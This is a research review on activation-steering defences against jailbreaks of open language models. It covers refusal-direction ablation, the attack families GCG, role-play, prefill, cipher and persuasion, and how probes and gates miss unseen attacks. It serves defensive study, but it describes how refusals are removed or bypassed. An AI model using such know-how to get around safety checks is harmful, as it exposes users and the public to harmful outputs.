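# Safety defences built on fixed activation directions: do they generalise to new attacks, languages and data without retuning?

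## How a fixed-direction defence works and what counts as retuning

A fixed-direction defence protects a language model by working on its activations, the numbers inside the model, instead of on its input or output text. Its developers find one direction in these activations, choose a few settings, and change nothing afterwards. Some of these defences read the direction to detect harmful requests, while others push the model along it so that it refuses. Developers call them plug-and-play because, in principle, they need no refitting for new attacks, other languages or different kinds of users. The method needs access to the model's internals, so researchers mostly test it on open models, typically with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

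### Activations, layers and jailbreaks

A chat model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, a common test model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Each layer adds its results to the activation and passes it to the next layer. A token's activation can include information from earlier tokens, so the last token's activation carries information about the whole request. The model uses that activation to predict the first token of its answer.

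An activation is then a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space along which some property varies, such as how harmful the request is. The idea that a single straight line can capture such a property is a widely held hypothesis.

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. A jailbreak is a change to the prompt that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks built by the same method form an attack family, and prompts from different families look very different. Role-play scripts tell the model to adopt a persona without rules. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) appends a string of optimised, mostly unreadable tokens. Other attacks put the request into the past tense or encode it in a cipher. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that get a harmful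 answer.

### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is difference-in-means. One runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activation at the same layer and token each time, and subtracts the averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The usual causal test is to remove the direction r from the activation h and see whether the model stops refusing. The new activation is h' = h − (h·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

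Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this recipe to 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference at every layer and at each of the template tokens that follow the user's text, which gave a pool of candidate vectors. They then used another 32 prompts of each kind to pick the candidate that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other change in behaviour. Removing the chosen direction at all layers cut refusals on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to give the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

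The finding helped attackers at least as much as defenders, since anyone with the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model could remove its refusals for under five dollars of computing. It also offered a clue to how jailbreaks work. In a test of one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, the suffix reduced the refusal signal at the last token to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. Arditi and colleagues describe the paper as "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to extract the direction, and they leave open whether the direction represents refusal, harm, danger or something without a simple name.

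Later work identified more than one relevant direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) described a cone of directions that control refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a refusal direction from a harmfulness direction. Adding the refusal direction makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. The harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests whether or not the model refuses them. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the last token of the template after it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Typical cosine similarities between them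 were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means parallel and 0 perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the 11 gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. For someone building a defence, the exact choice of refusal direction therefore matters less than how strongly to steer along it.

### Steering, worked through in two dimensions

Steering means changing activations along a direction while the model runs. In its basic form it is one addition:

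h' = h + a·r

Here h is the activation and a is the steering strength. Arditi and colleagues add r at its natural length, whereas Joad and colleagues first scale it to length 1, so that a alone sets how far the activation moves. Strengths from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

In an invented model with only two numbers per activation, harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1), so their difference r is (2, 0) and the unit direction is (1, 0). A jailbreak shifts a harmful request to (1.2, 3). Its first coordinate is now close to that of the harmless requests, and its second is outside the range of both groups of prompts used to compute r. Steering by a distance of 2 along the unit direction moves the request to (3.2, 3). This returns the first coordinate to the harmful range but leaves the second at 3 instead of 1, as steering at any strength would, because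 the second coordinate of r is zero. The defence works if the later layers base refusal on the first coordinate alone, but if the second matters too, the model may still comply.

The same push moves an average harmless request from (1, 1) to (3, 1), where the average harmful request lies. The likely result is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Many defences therefore add a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and outputs a score, and a gate, a rule that applies steering only when the score passes a threshold. The gate spares harmless requests, but a jailbreak can now defeat the gate as well as the steering. In the toy model, the natural probe is the first coordinate, with a threshold of 2, halfway between the averages. The jailbroken request scores only 1.2, so the gate doesn't apply the push that would have moved it in the right direction.

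### The settings that stay frozen

A fixed-direction defence has at least four settings: the direction itself, the layer, the token position and the strength. A probe or gate also has a threshold. All of these depend on the model. Joad and colleagues steer Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 with a strength of 100, and Llama-3-8B at layer 16 with a strength of 2.5. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. Real pipelines have more settings. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which uses steering to produce training data, lists 14.

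A fixed-direction defence needs a new fit for each new model, which is consistent with the plug-and-play claim. That claim is about whether the fitted defence still works when the model stays the same and the requests change. Retuning here means refitting or reselecting any of the settings after seeing data from the new attack, language or source.

Steering methods are often called "training-free", but a training-free method can still need retuning. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) describe an early gated defence in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. They update no weights, but they choose the strength and layers of the steering by hand and run a grid search to set the gate's threshold, its layer and whether a high or a low score opens it. Most of their experiments take under an hour to replicate, with the grid search taking the most time. Even so, a defence is not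 plug-and play if a developer has to repeat this work for every new attack. A model that was fine-tuned once, at great expense, and never changed again would be closer to plug-and-play.

### Hidden retuning

Retuning can also happen before publication, where readers have trouble spotting it. Suppose a team tests a defence at 20 strengths against ten attacks and reports the lowest attack success rate, 4%. The direction and the model's weights never changed, but the team used the test attacks to choose the strength, so a user who faces a different attack has no reason to expect 4%. An attack counts as unseen only if the team used no data from its family to fit the defence or choose its settings.

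Several published studies appear to choose settings using the same results they report, or come close to it. In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tried layers 14, 20, 25 and 31. Their tables give the "best drop" in unsafe responses for each category of harm, but the layer that produced it varies from row to row. For Llama2-7B, it is layer 31 for adult content and layer 14 for physical harm. In a deployed system, the layer would have to be chosen before the results were known. *SafeSteer* (2025), a defence for models that take both images and text, justifies a steering strength of 1.0 for LLaVA-v1.5 on the grounds that attack success is lowest and utility highest at that value. If the main results use the same attacks, the strength was tuned on the attacks used to test it.

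Picking one strength out of 20 this way leaks far less information than fitting a vector of 4,096 numbers, so it may inflate the results only slightly if a wide range of strengths works equally well, but it could inflate them a lot if the range is narrow. The strength controls the trade-off between stopping attacks and refusing harmless users.

The remedy is to choose settings on data kept separate from the test set. In its multiple-choice experiments, *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) selects the configuration on a validation set and scores it on a separate test set. Joad and colleagues choose their layer and token position on a held-out pool. For strength, they use the smallest value that brings refusals of harmful prompts to at least 90% while keeping over-refusal under a set limit. A rule like this can be applied using plain harmful and harmless prompts, without any jailbreaks.

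### Which attacks count as unseen

The data used to fit the direction matter in the same way. Some developers fit it only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Every attack family is then new to the direction, so any success against jailbreaks is generalisation, provided the other settings were also chosen without attack data. Others fit it on attack prompts, so only the attack families they left out can test whether the defence generalises. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a steering method that learns from malicious prompts, which belongs to the second group if those prompts include jailbreaks.

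Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, provide the clearest example of a direction computed without attack prompts, which they excluded to avoid data leakage. They pool the last-token activations of benign and harmful prompts and take the first principal component, the line along which the pooled points vary most. During use, they add this direction to the last token's activation, but only in the 5% of coordinates where the direction is largest, because changing every coordinate made ordinary answers worse.

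Shen and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each model. They found the range in which answers stayed coherent, from −0.6 to 0.6 for Llama-3-8B and from −12 to 16 for Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 20 values from it. Their account of the procedure gives no rule for choosing the value behind each headline result. One of their examples suggests that the results can be sensitive to this choice. The jailbreak seeks an anonymous letter attacking a colleague's biracial marriage by asking how people wrote such letters in the past. Without steering, the model answers. At a strength of 0.28, it refuses the jailbreak but still agrees to write a friendly letter congratulating the couple. At 0.51, it refuses to write the friendly letter too.

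With that caveat, Jailbreak Antidote's results are strong. Against ten attack methods, the defence raised the average share of harmful prompts blocked from 68.9% to 99.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 61.4% to 100% on Llama-3-70B, with a smaller gain on Llama-3.1-8B, from 63.1% to 78.0%. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary helpfulness, changed little on most models. The table lists identical blocking rates for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B under all eight conditions, which looks like a copying error. Jailbreak Antidote has since become a standard point of comparison, for instance in *TERM* (2026). *FineSteer* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the fixed vector performs poorly against attacks that use ciphers or code.

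### Why developers want a defence they can leave alone

Much of the appeal of fixed-direction defences is that they avoid the demands of safety training, which needs a great deal of computing and large sets of examples from human annotators or other models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that later fine-tuning for an unrelated task can undo safety training. They also argue that a company may need to change, at short notice, what its model refuses, and that retraining from scratch each time is not feasible. They therefore call for "more modular, plug-and-play-type safety steering methods".

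Their own method computes one vector per category of harm, so an operator could in principle switch categories on and off. It subtracts harmful from harmless, the reverse of Arditi and colleagues' order, and adds the result to the output of the model's attention components to move the model towards harmless text instead of refusal. On Llama3-8B, the share of unsafe responses to adult-content questions fell from 87.5% to zero. Coherence, scored by a reward model, also fell from 2.45 to 1.44, so some of the drop in unsafe responses may have come from answers that made little sense. On Llama2-7B, the same procedure reduced unsafe responses only from 70% to 60%.

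Shen and colleagues' defence is also fast to prepare, taking 54 seconds for Llama-3-8B and about five and a half minutes for Qwen-2-72B on one or two A100 graphics processors. The defended models took between 0.79 and 1.04 times as long to answer as undefended ones, and were often faster on harmful prompts because refusals are short. The preparation times almost certainly don't include a search over 20 strengths, which would require generating and grading answers at each one. This matters little if the search is done only once, but if every new attack requires another search, searching becomes the main work of maintaining the defence, and it can't start until someone notices the attack.

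### The argument in six premises

The economic case therefore depends on the empirical premises below. A developer relies on them when setting the direction, layer, token position, strength and threshold once and expecting protection from then on. If a premise is false, steering could still be useful, but the defence would need retuning or a different design in the cases that premise covers.

1. **Shared signal.** Different jailbreaks act on the same internal signal, so that one direction can detect or counteract all of them.
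2. **Unseen attacks.** A defence fitted on some attacks, or on none, also stops attack families that played no part in fitting it or choosing its settings.
3. **One strength.** A single steering strength is enough to make the model refuse disguised harmful requests and small enough to leave harmless ones alone.
4. **Languages.** A direction found with prompts in one language, usually English, has the same effect in others.
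5. **Thresholds.** Where the defence uses a probe or a gate, a threshold chosen on one collection of prompts keeps roughly the same error rates on prompts from elsewhere.
6. **Adaptive attackers.** People who design or search for prompts against this particular defence cannot reliably find ones that get past it.

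## Whether different attacks act on the same internal signal

The first premise is that different jailbreaks act on one shared internal signal. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested this early on in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, using 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful prompts and four chat models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. All four models are old now and were easy to jailbreak, with the most effective attack on each working on more than 96% of the prompts.

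### Jailbreak vectors

A jailbreak vector is the average change in activation that one type of jailbreak causes. To compute it, Ball and colleagues ran each harmful request with and without the jailbreak, subtracted one activation from the other, and averaged over the requests:

v = mean of (activation with the jailbreak − activation of the same request without it)

They read the activations in the middle layer, at the tag that marks the end of the instruction. Both versions contain the same request, so subtracting one set of activations from the other removes most of the request's content and leaves the effect of the jailbreak.

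The jailbreaks were varied. AIM has the model play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli. Payload splitting cuts the request into fragments and asks for an answer to the joined text. The "distractors" attack hides the request among harmless writing tasks. The individual shifts clustered by jailbreak type, and even the GCG suffixes, which differ from prompt to prompt, formed their own cluster. But the vectors also pointed partly in the same direction, with a positive cosine similarity for every pair, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

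In their main experiment, Ball and colleagues tested whether the jailbreak vector from one attack type could stop other types. For each model, they chose 12 to 14 attack types that worked well and took 20 successful examples of each, none of which had been used to compute that type's vector. The attack success rate before steering was therefore 100% by design. They then reran these examples while subtracting one jailbreak vector at every token. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length.

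| Model | Attack types tested | Average success after subtracting a jailbreak vector (lowest to highest) | After a random vector | After the "Italian" vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 13 | 0–13% | 66% | 36% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13 | 0–14% | 57% | 15% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 12 | 0–0.4% | 61% | 4% |
| MPT 7B | 14 | 0–11% | 71% | not tested |

The GCG vector brought the average to zero on all three models where GCG worked well enough to test. Adding jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect, making the models answer between 27% and 93% of them, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. Ball and colleagues took the choice of layer from earlier work and used one multiplier throughout, so a search over settings is unlikely to explain the results. Ball and Panickssery (2024) nevertheless call the evidence "preliminary" in *Jailbreak steering generalization*, their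 short summary of the study.

### How far the transfer result goes

Some vectors worked less well against certain attack types than they did on average. On MPT 7B, 55% of the attacks with style rules still worked when the defence used the vector from an attack that asks for a Wikipedia article. On Vicuna 13B, 35% of AIM attacks still worked against a similar Wikipedia vector. The averages also include each vector's effect on its own attack type, but leaving this out raises the highest average only from 13.9% to 15%.

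With 20 examples per type, a single answer changes the success rate by five percentage points, and zero successes are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Because the test starts only from successful attacks, any disturbance can only lower the rate. This helps explain why even random vectors stopped 29% to 43% of the attacks. Some of those attacks failed because the vector broke the model's output. In one case, a random vector reduced the success rate to zero because Vicuna 13B produced only a line break.

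Ball and colleagues scaled all the vectors to the same length. This allows a fair comparison of their directions, but doesn't show how much a defence would have to change the activations to counter each attack. The test also leaves out attack types that rarely worked, and the study excluded two common text encodings and multi-turn conversations from the start.

The largest gap is that Ball and colleagues report no test in which they subtracted a jailbreak vector while the model answered a harmless request. If subtracting the vector had made the model refuse every request, it would have scored just as well in the transfer test, so the results don't show how often the method causes the model to refuse harmless requests. They did steer some harmless requests with a different vector, a harmfulness direction, to show that adding it causes refusal. Vicuna 13B then declined to name online communities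 for gardeners.

### A shared component is less than a single mechanism

A cosine similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because part of it comes from how the vectors are built. All of them start from the same point, the average plain request. Two vectors of equal length with this similarity are 60 degrees apart, so their end points form an equilateral triangle with the starting point. The two groups of jailbroken prompts are then as far from each other as they are from the plain requests. Three unrelated points in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically form a similar triangle.

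The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Translating a request into Italian worked as a jailbreak on under 1% of prompts in Qwen, yet subtracting the Italian vector cut the success rate of effective jailbreaks on that model to 4%, averaged over the attack types. Subtracting almost any of these vectors may simply push a prompt back towards the plain harmful requests, which the model refuses. On Vicuna 13B, however, subtracting the Italian vector left 36% of attacks working, far more than subtracting the vector from any effective jailbreak. On that model, at least, the effective jailbreaks seem to share something that the Italian prompts lack.

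In an invented model with three numbers per activation, attack A shifts a harmful request by (−2, 2, 0) and attack B shifts it by (−2, 0, 2). The two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If a defence subtracts A's vector from a request disguised with B, a shift of (0, −2, 2) remains. The first number is back to normal, but the other two are wrong, and the activation is as far from that of the plain request as it was before the subtraction. As in the earlier example with two numbers, the outcome depends on whether the later layers use the remaining shift.

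The first number is the component that both attacks share. A fixed steering direction needs a component that is enough to bring back refusal whatever else the attack has changed, and a push large enough for the attack at hand. It doesn't need the much stronger claim of a single mechanism, in which every attack succeeds through that number alone and the rest of its shift makes no difference. Ball and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that a component sufficient to bring back refusal exists in four older models, at least for the attacks they tested.

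A detector depends more than steering does on how attacks change the signal it reads, because disguised requests must still score on the harmful side of its threshold. If all attacks lowered the same signal, that would help steering, but a detector that relied on a high signal would fail. It therefore matters which component the attacks share.

### Whether jailbreaks make requests look harmless

Ball and colleagues suggest that the shared signal may be harmfulness. Under their harmfulness-suppression hypothesis, a jailbreak makes the model represent a request as less harmful, so the request does not trigger a refusal. To test this, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with most of the same words, and computed a harmfulness direction from the two sets. They then measured how closely the model's activations aligned with that direction. For harmful questions without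 a jailbreak, the alignment rose steeply towards the end of the instruction. With a jailbreak, it was usually much lower at that point, most clearly in Vicuna 13B and least clearly in MPT 7B.

However, a larger drop didn't mean a higher success rate. The attacks that hid requests among distractors or poems tended to lower the reading most, yet the poems worked on only 33% of prompts in Vicuna 13B and 30% in Qwen. A role-play with an "evil confidant" lowered it much less in Qwen but worked on 97% of prompts there. Ball and colleagues conclude that harmfulness suppression may not be the only mechanism, and stress that their evidence is correlational. They also examined a helpfulness direction in Vicuna 13B to see whether jailbreaks succeed by making the model more helpful, but could draw no firm conclusion.

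Ball and colleagues' choice of where to take the reading is also a problem, because Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal there. A successful jailbreak would then score low because the model is about to comply, even if the model still represents the request as harmful. Ball and colleagues knew of a similar finding by Arditi and colleagues, so they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens of the instruction. The pattern was similar, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

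Zhao and colleagues' evidence for separate harmfulness and refusal signals includes a causal test. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering along either direction ordinarily makes a model refuse, but in this task a stronger harmfulness signal should produce "Certainly", the answer that sounds like agreement. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction did change the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No".

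They then found that jailbreaks using GCG suffixes or ready-made prompt templates generally lowered the refusal signal but in some cases left the harm signal high. Persuasion attacks, which rephrase the request with arguments for answering it, sometimes also lowered the harm signal enough for the request to register as harmless. Among jailbreaks that had fooled the model, a detector that reads the harm signal at the end of the user's instruction caught 91% to 100% of the GCG attacks and 54% to 100% of the templates, but only 42% to 75% of the persuasion attacks, depending on the model.

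Attacks can therefore jailbreak these models in at least two ways. They can weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, or they can make the model represent the request as harmless. Pushing the model towards refusal could in principle work against both, since both succeed by preventing a refusal. A harm detector is well suited to catching attacks that weaken only refusal, but much less suited to catching persuasion. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, so a harm detector fitted on one category may work poorly on another.

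### More than one refusal direction

Refusal may not be a single signal either. Difference-in-means returns one vector per layer and token, so it can't show how many other vectors would have the same effect. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* uses gradient descent to search for other refusal directions whose removal leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, it found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal to some degree, though some directions in the higher-dimensional cones were much less effective.

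Two perpendicular directions in such a cone can still belong to one mechanism. When the researchers removed one direction, the reading along another, perpendicular to it, also fell in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the reading along the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that passed. Those found later were generally weaker on their own. On Gemma 2 2B, however, removing each additional direction made the jailbreak more effective, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

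An attacker can act on these directions through the prompt alone. The researchers trained GCG suffixes both to get a compliant answer and to suppress the first independent direction, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that such an attack is possible, but it doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks work this way. The search for directions used the same target answers every time, and those answers came from steering with the difference-in-means direction, so the mechanisms it found may be less distinct than they appear.

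A cone of refusal directions mostly helps steering, which is consistent with Joad and colleagues' finding that the exact choice of refusal direction matters little. However, a detector that reads only one of these directions could miss an attack that weakens refusal along another.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue that different jailbreaks rely on distinct mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained probes to predict from the activations which attempts would succeed. The probes did well on familiar types of attack but transferred inconsistently to types left out of training. When the researchers used the probes to steer the models, non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones, which suggests that a linear direction misses part of what makes a jailbreak work.

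The apparent conflict between Kirch and colleagues' result and Ball and colleagues' may arise because the two experiments test different things. A probe can learn features that correlate with success in one family of attacks, such as a particular format, without those features causing the success. It will then fail on other families even if all of them share a component. Ball and colleagues subtracted a vector and checked whether the model refused, which is closer to what a steering defence does. Their test is therefore better evidence about steering, while Kirch and colleagues' is better evidence about detection.

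### When the attacker starts the answer

In a prefill attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged but writes the start of the model's answer, for instance a cheerful promise of step-by-step instructions, and the model continues from there. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked the harm and refusal signals through such a prefix token by token. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how an activation inside the model affects the words it will produce. With it, they built refusal directions from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness direction from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous".

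Both signals weakened as the prefix grew longer, but the refusal signal weakened faster. By the end of the prefix it had fallen to the level seen for harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level. In attacks that failed, the refusal signal recovered more strongly once the model began to write its own text. This is further evidence that the two signals can diverge, from much newer models than those Ball and colleagues studied.

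Yang and colleagues' defence, J-Anchor, reads both signals just before the answer begins. If either is high enough, it sets a target for refusal and raises the activations to that target whenever they fall below it. The researchers compared J-Anchor with a fixed refusal vector and with a version of J-Anchor that uses a single difference-in-means direction per layer. The table gives attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The first number in each cell is for a short prefix and the second for a prefix of 500 tokens.

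| Model | No defence | Fixed refusal vector | One direction per layer, adaptive strength | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% / 90.4% | 42.8% / 87.5% | 1.3% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.7% / 92.3% | 85.6% / 93.9% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% / 91.7% | 82.8% / 91.1% | 1.0% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% / 90.7% | 5.8% / 67.7% | 4.8% / 17.9% | 3.8% / 11.5% |

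The fixed vector did little against prefill attacks except on Qwen3-8B, and it raised refusals on safe prompts from 4–12% to 28–80%. Yang and colleagues had already halved its strength because the standard setting caused too much over-refusal. The version with one direction per layer did far better, even though its directions came from harmful and harmless prompts without a prefix. A fixed direction can therefore undo a prefill attack if the steering strength adapts to the request and to how far refusal has fallen.

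The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength, though, because the fixed vector acts at one layer and the adaptive version at many. Yang and colleagues also chose the adaptive version's strength multiplier and gate threshold by its results against the short prefix, on the same benchmarks they report. The long prefix is a fairer test because they reused those settings for it, but it belongs to the same attack family. On Gemma-4-E4B, even random directions cut attack success to 0.3%, so that model's results are weak evidence about which direction is right. On the other three models, random directions left 35% to 50% of the short-prefix attacks working.

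J-Anchor also relies on the model detecting risk in the request before the prefix begins. That is a reasonable assumption for the plainly worded requests in these tests. But a persuasion attack that lowers the harm signal could weaken both the gate and the target, and an attacker could combine it with a prefill.

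## How well defences fitted on known attacks stop unseen ones

Many jailbreaks share a component, so a defence fitted on some of them could in principle stop others. In practice, the defence must also leave harmless requests alone, so many defences rely on a probe or gate, which developers usually fit on examples. A new attack that doesn't resemble those examples may get through, even if the steering direction would have stopped it. AlphaSteer's developers and a rival team both tested it on unseen attacks and got very different results.

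### How AlphaSteer sets the size of the push

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed addition h' = h + a·r with

h' = h + λΔh

Δ is a matrix that turns the request's own activation into a push, and λ is the steering strength. Sheng and colleagues compute Δ once for each steered layer, in three steps.

First, they sort 720 harmful requests into those the model refused and those it answered, then compute a refusal direction r by difference-in-means between the two groups. Because all the requests are harmful, r reflects the difference between refusing and complying, not between harmful and harmless requests.

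The second step protects harmless requests. Sheng and colleagues collect activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and look for their null space, the directions in which these activations have no extent. Real activations extend at least slightly in nearly every direction, so the team treats the 60% of directions in which they extend least as the null space and builds Δ to ignore the other 40%. A harmless activation h lies almost entirely in that 40%, so Δh is close to zero.

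Third, they fit Δ by linear regression so that Δh is as close as possible to r on 2,000 malicious prompts, with a penalty on large values to reduce overfitting.

The regression has the same target for every malicious prompt, and this makes the solution simpler than it looks. Its formula starts with a matrix whose columns are all copies of r, and multiplying such a matrix by anything else can only produce multiples of r. The push is therefore always

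Δh = (w·h) r

where w is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The direction never changes. The score w·h only sets how far the activation moves along it, and should be near 0 for harmless requests and near 1 for malicious ones like those in the fitting data. AlphaSteer is thus a fixed-direction defence with a graded gate: a linear probe sets the strength instead of switching the steering on or off.

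### AlphaSteer's own results

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer against seven attack families, applying each to 100 harmful questions from the public AdvBench test set. AlphaSteer raised the average share of attacks blocked from 48.0% to 91.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.6% to 97.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.7% to 98.2% on Gemma-2-9B. The weakest result was 63%, against ciphers on Llama. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the Llama model still answered 91.2%, compared with 92.4% without the defence.

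Sheng and colleagues say that all seven attack families were unseen. Half of the 2,000 malicious prompts in the fitting data came from JailbreakV-28K, a jailbreak benchmark, but they say they excluded the attack families and questions used in the test. As a check, they measured the word overlap between fitting and test prompts with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1, and found an average of 0.05. This rules out near-copies, but it is weaker evidence that the attacks differ in kind, because two role-play scripts can use the same trick in different words.

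Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with ordinary fine-tuning by training the same Llama model to refuse, using the same amount of data. The fine-tuned model blocked 68.6% of attacks on average and did no better than the undefended model against ReNeLLM, an attack that hides requests inside tasks such as editing a LaTeX table. AlphaSteer blocked all of the ReNeLLM attacks and took 90 seconds to fit, while fine-tuning took 20 minutes.

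AlphaSteer can fail on a new attack in two ways. Either pushing along the direction r doesn't bring back refusal, or the score w·h is too low and the push is too small. Sheng and colleagues' results suggest that the score is the weaker part. When they added r at a constant strength to every request, the models blocked 100% of attacks on Llama and Qwen and 99.4% on Gemma. This included all the cipher attacks on Llama, where AlphaSteer had missed 37%. But with constant steering, Llama answered only 4% of the safe XSTest questions, so it can't replace AlphaSteer. Some answers counted as blocks may also have been broken output, because the judge model could only label an answer as a refusal or a jailbreak. In one published example, the model answered an encoded request with gibberish both with and without the constant push.

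The second step has a similar trade-off. If an attack makes a request's activation resemble those of harmless requests, most of that activation falls in the part that Δ does not act on. When Sheng and colleagues limited Δ to 10% of directions on Llama, it blocked 63% of ReNeLLM attacks instead of 100%. When they raised the limit to 90%, it blocked 98% of the ciphers, but the model answered slightly fewer of the safe questions (88.4%).

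A further test used FlipAttack, which disguises requests by flipping their characters or words. At the default strength of 0.5, AlphaSteer blocked between 84% and 100% of these attacks on Llama, depending on the variant. At 0.4, it blocked only 2%, 0% and 15% for three of the variants. AlphaSteer blocked 99% of attacks from AdvPrompter, which uses another language model to write readable suffixes, at a strength of only 0.1. A developer who had chosen 0.4 after testing on AdvPrompter alone would therefore have had almost no protection against those three FlipAttack variants.

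### A retest with the attack families under control

Sheng and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer once, on a broad mixture of prompts. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted AlphaSteer to Mistral-7B, fitted separate versions on one, two, three or all six of their attack families, and tested each version on all six. Two of the families, PAIR and TAP, use an attacker model to rewrite the request until it works. Two others, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, automatically generate long jailbreak scripts.

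The measure is the StrongREJECT score, which rates how harmful and useful the answers are on a scale from 0 to 100. It is an average over answers, so it isn't directly comparable with Sheng and colleagues' share of attacks blocked. The last column gives the mean score for the three families left out of every partial fit.

| Families used for fitting | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot | Mean of last three |
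|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 | 56.3 |
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 32.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 | 30.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Chen and colleagues report average scores of 32.3, 29.2 and 29.6 on the unseen families for the three partial fits. These averages cover different sets of families, because each family added to the fit leaves the unseen group. On the three families that are unseen in all three fits, the average falls steadily but slowly, from 32.8 to 30.8 to 29.6.

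Some protection does transfer to unseen attacks. A version fitted on GCG suffixes alone cut the harmfulness of PAIR, TAP and few-shot attacks by about 42% compared with no defence. Adding two other attack families to the fit raised the reduction only to 47%, whereas including PAIR, TAP and few-shot attacks raised it to 87%. AutoDAN's score also fell, from 35.8 to 1.9, once it was included in the fit, but the score for GPTFuzz, another attack built on long scripts, barely changed.

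An invented model with four numbers per activation shows how this could happen. Suppose harmless requests vary only in the first number, so AlphaSteer's score can use the other three. For a plain harmful request, those three are (2, 0, 0). Attack A changes them to (0.5, 2, 0) and attack B to (0.5, 0, 2). If the score is fitted on plain harmful requests alone, and we ignore the penalty, it equals half the second number. The score is then 1 for plain harmful requests and 0.25 for both attacks, so the attacks get a quarter of the push. If the developer adds attack A to the fit, the score gains a term for the third number and A gets the full push. B still gets a quarter, because nothing in the fitting data gave the fourth number any weight. The same direction r might stop both attacks, and both lower the second number, but the term added for A relies on a change in the third number that B doesn't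 make.

Chen and colleagues have a rival method to promote, and they give few details of how they set up AlphaSteer on Mistral. A careless implementation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the same implementation did well when fitted on all six attack families. The steering strength could explain part of it. If the team used the same strength throughout, a larger one might have offset the lower scores on unseen attacks, but with more over-refusal. They don't report over-refusal for the partial fits. The retest also covers only one model, which was very easy to jailbreak without a defence.

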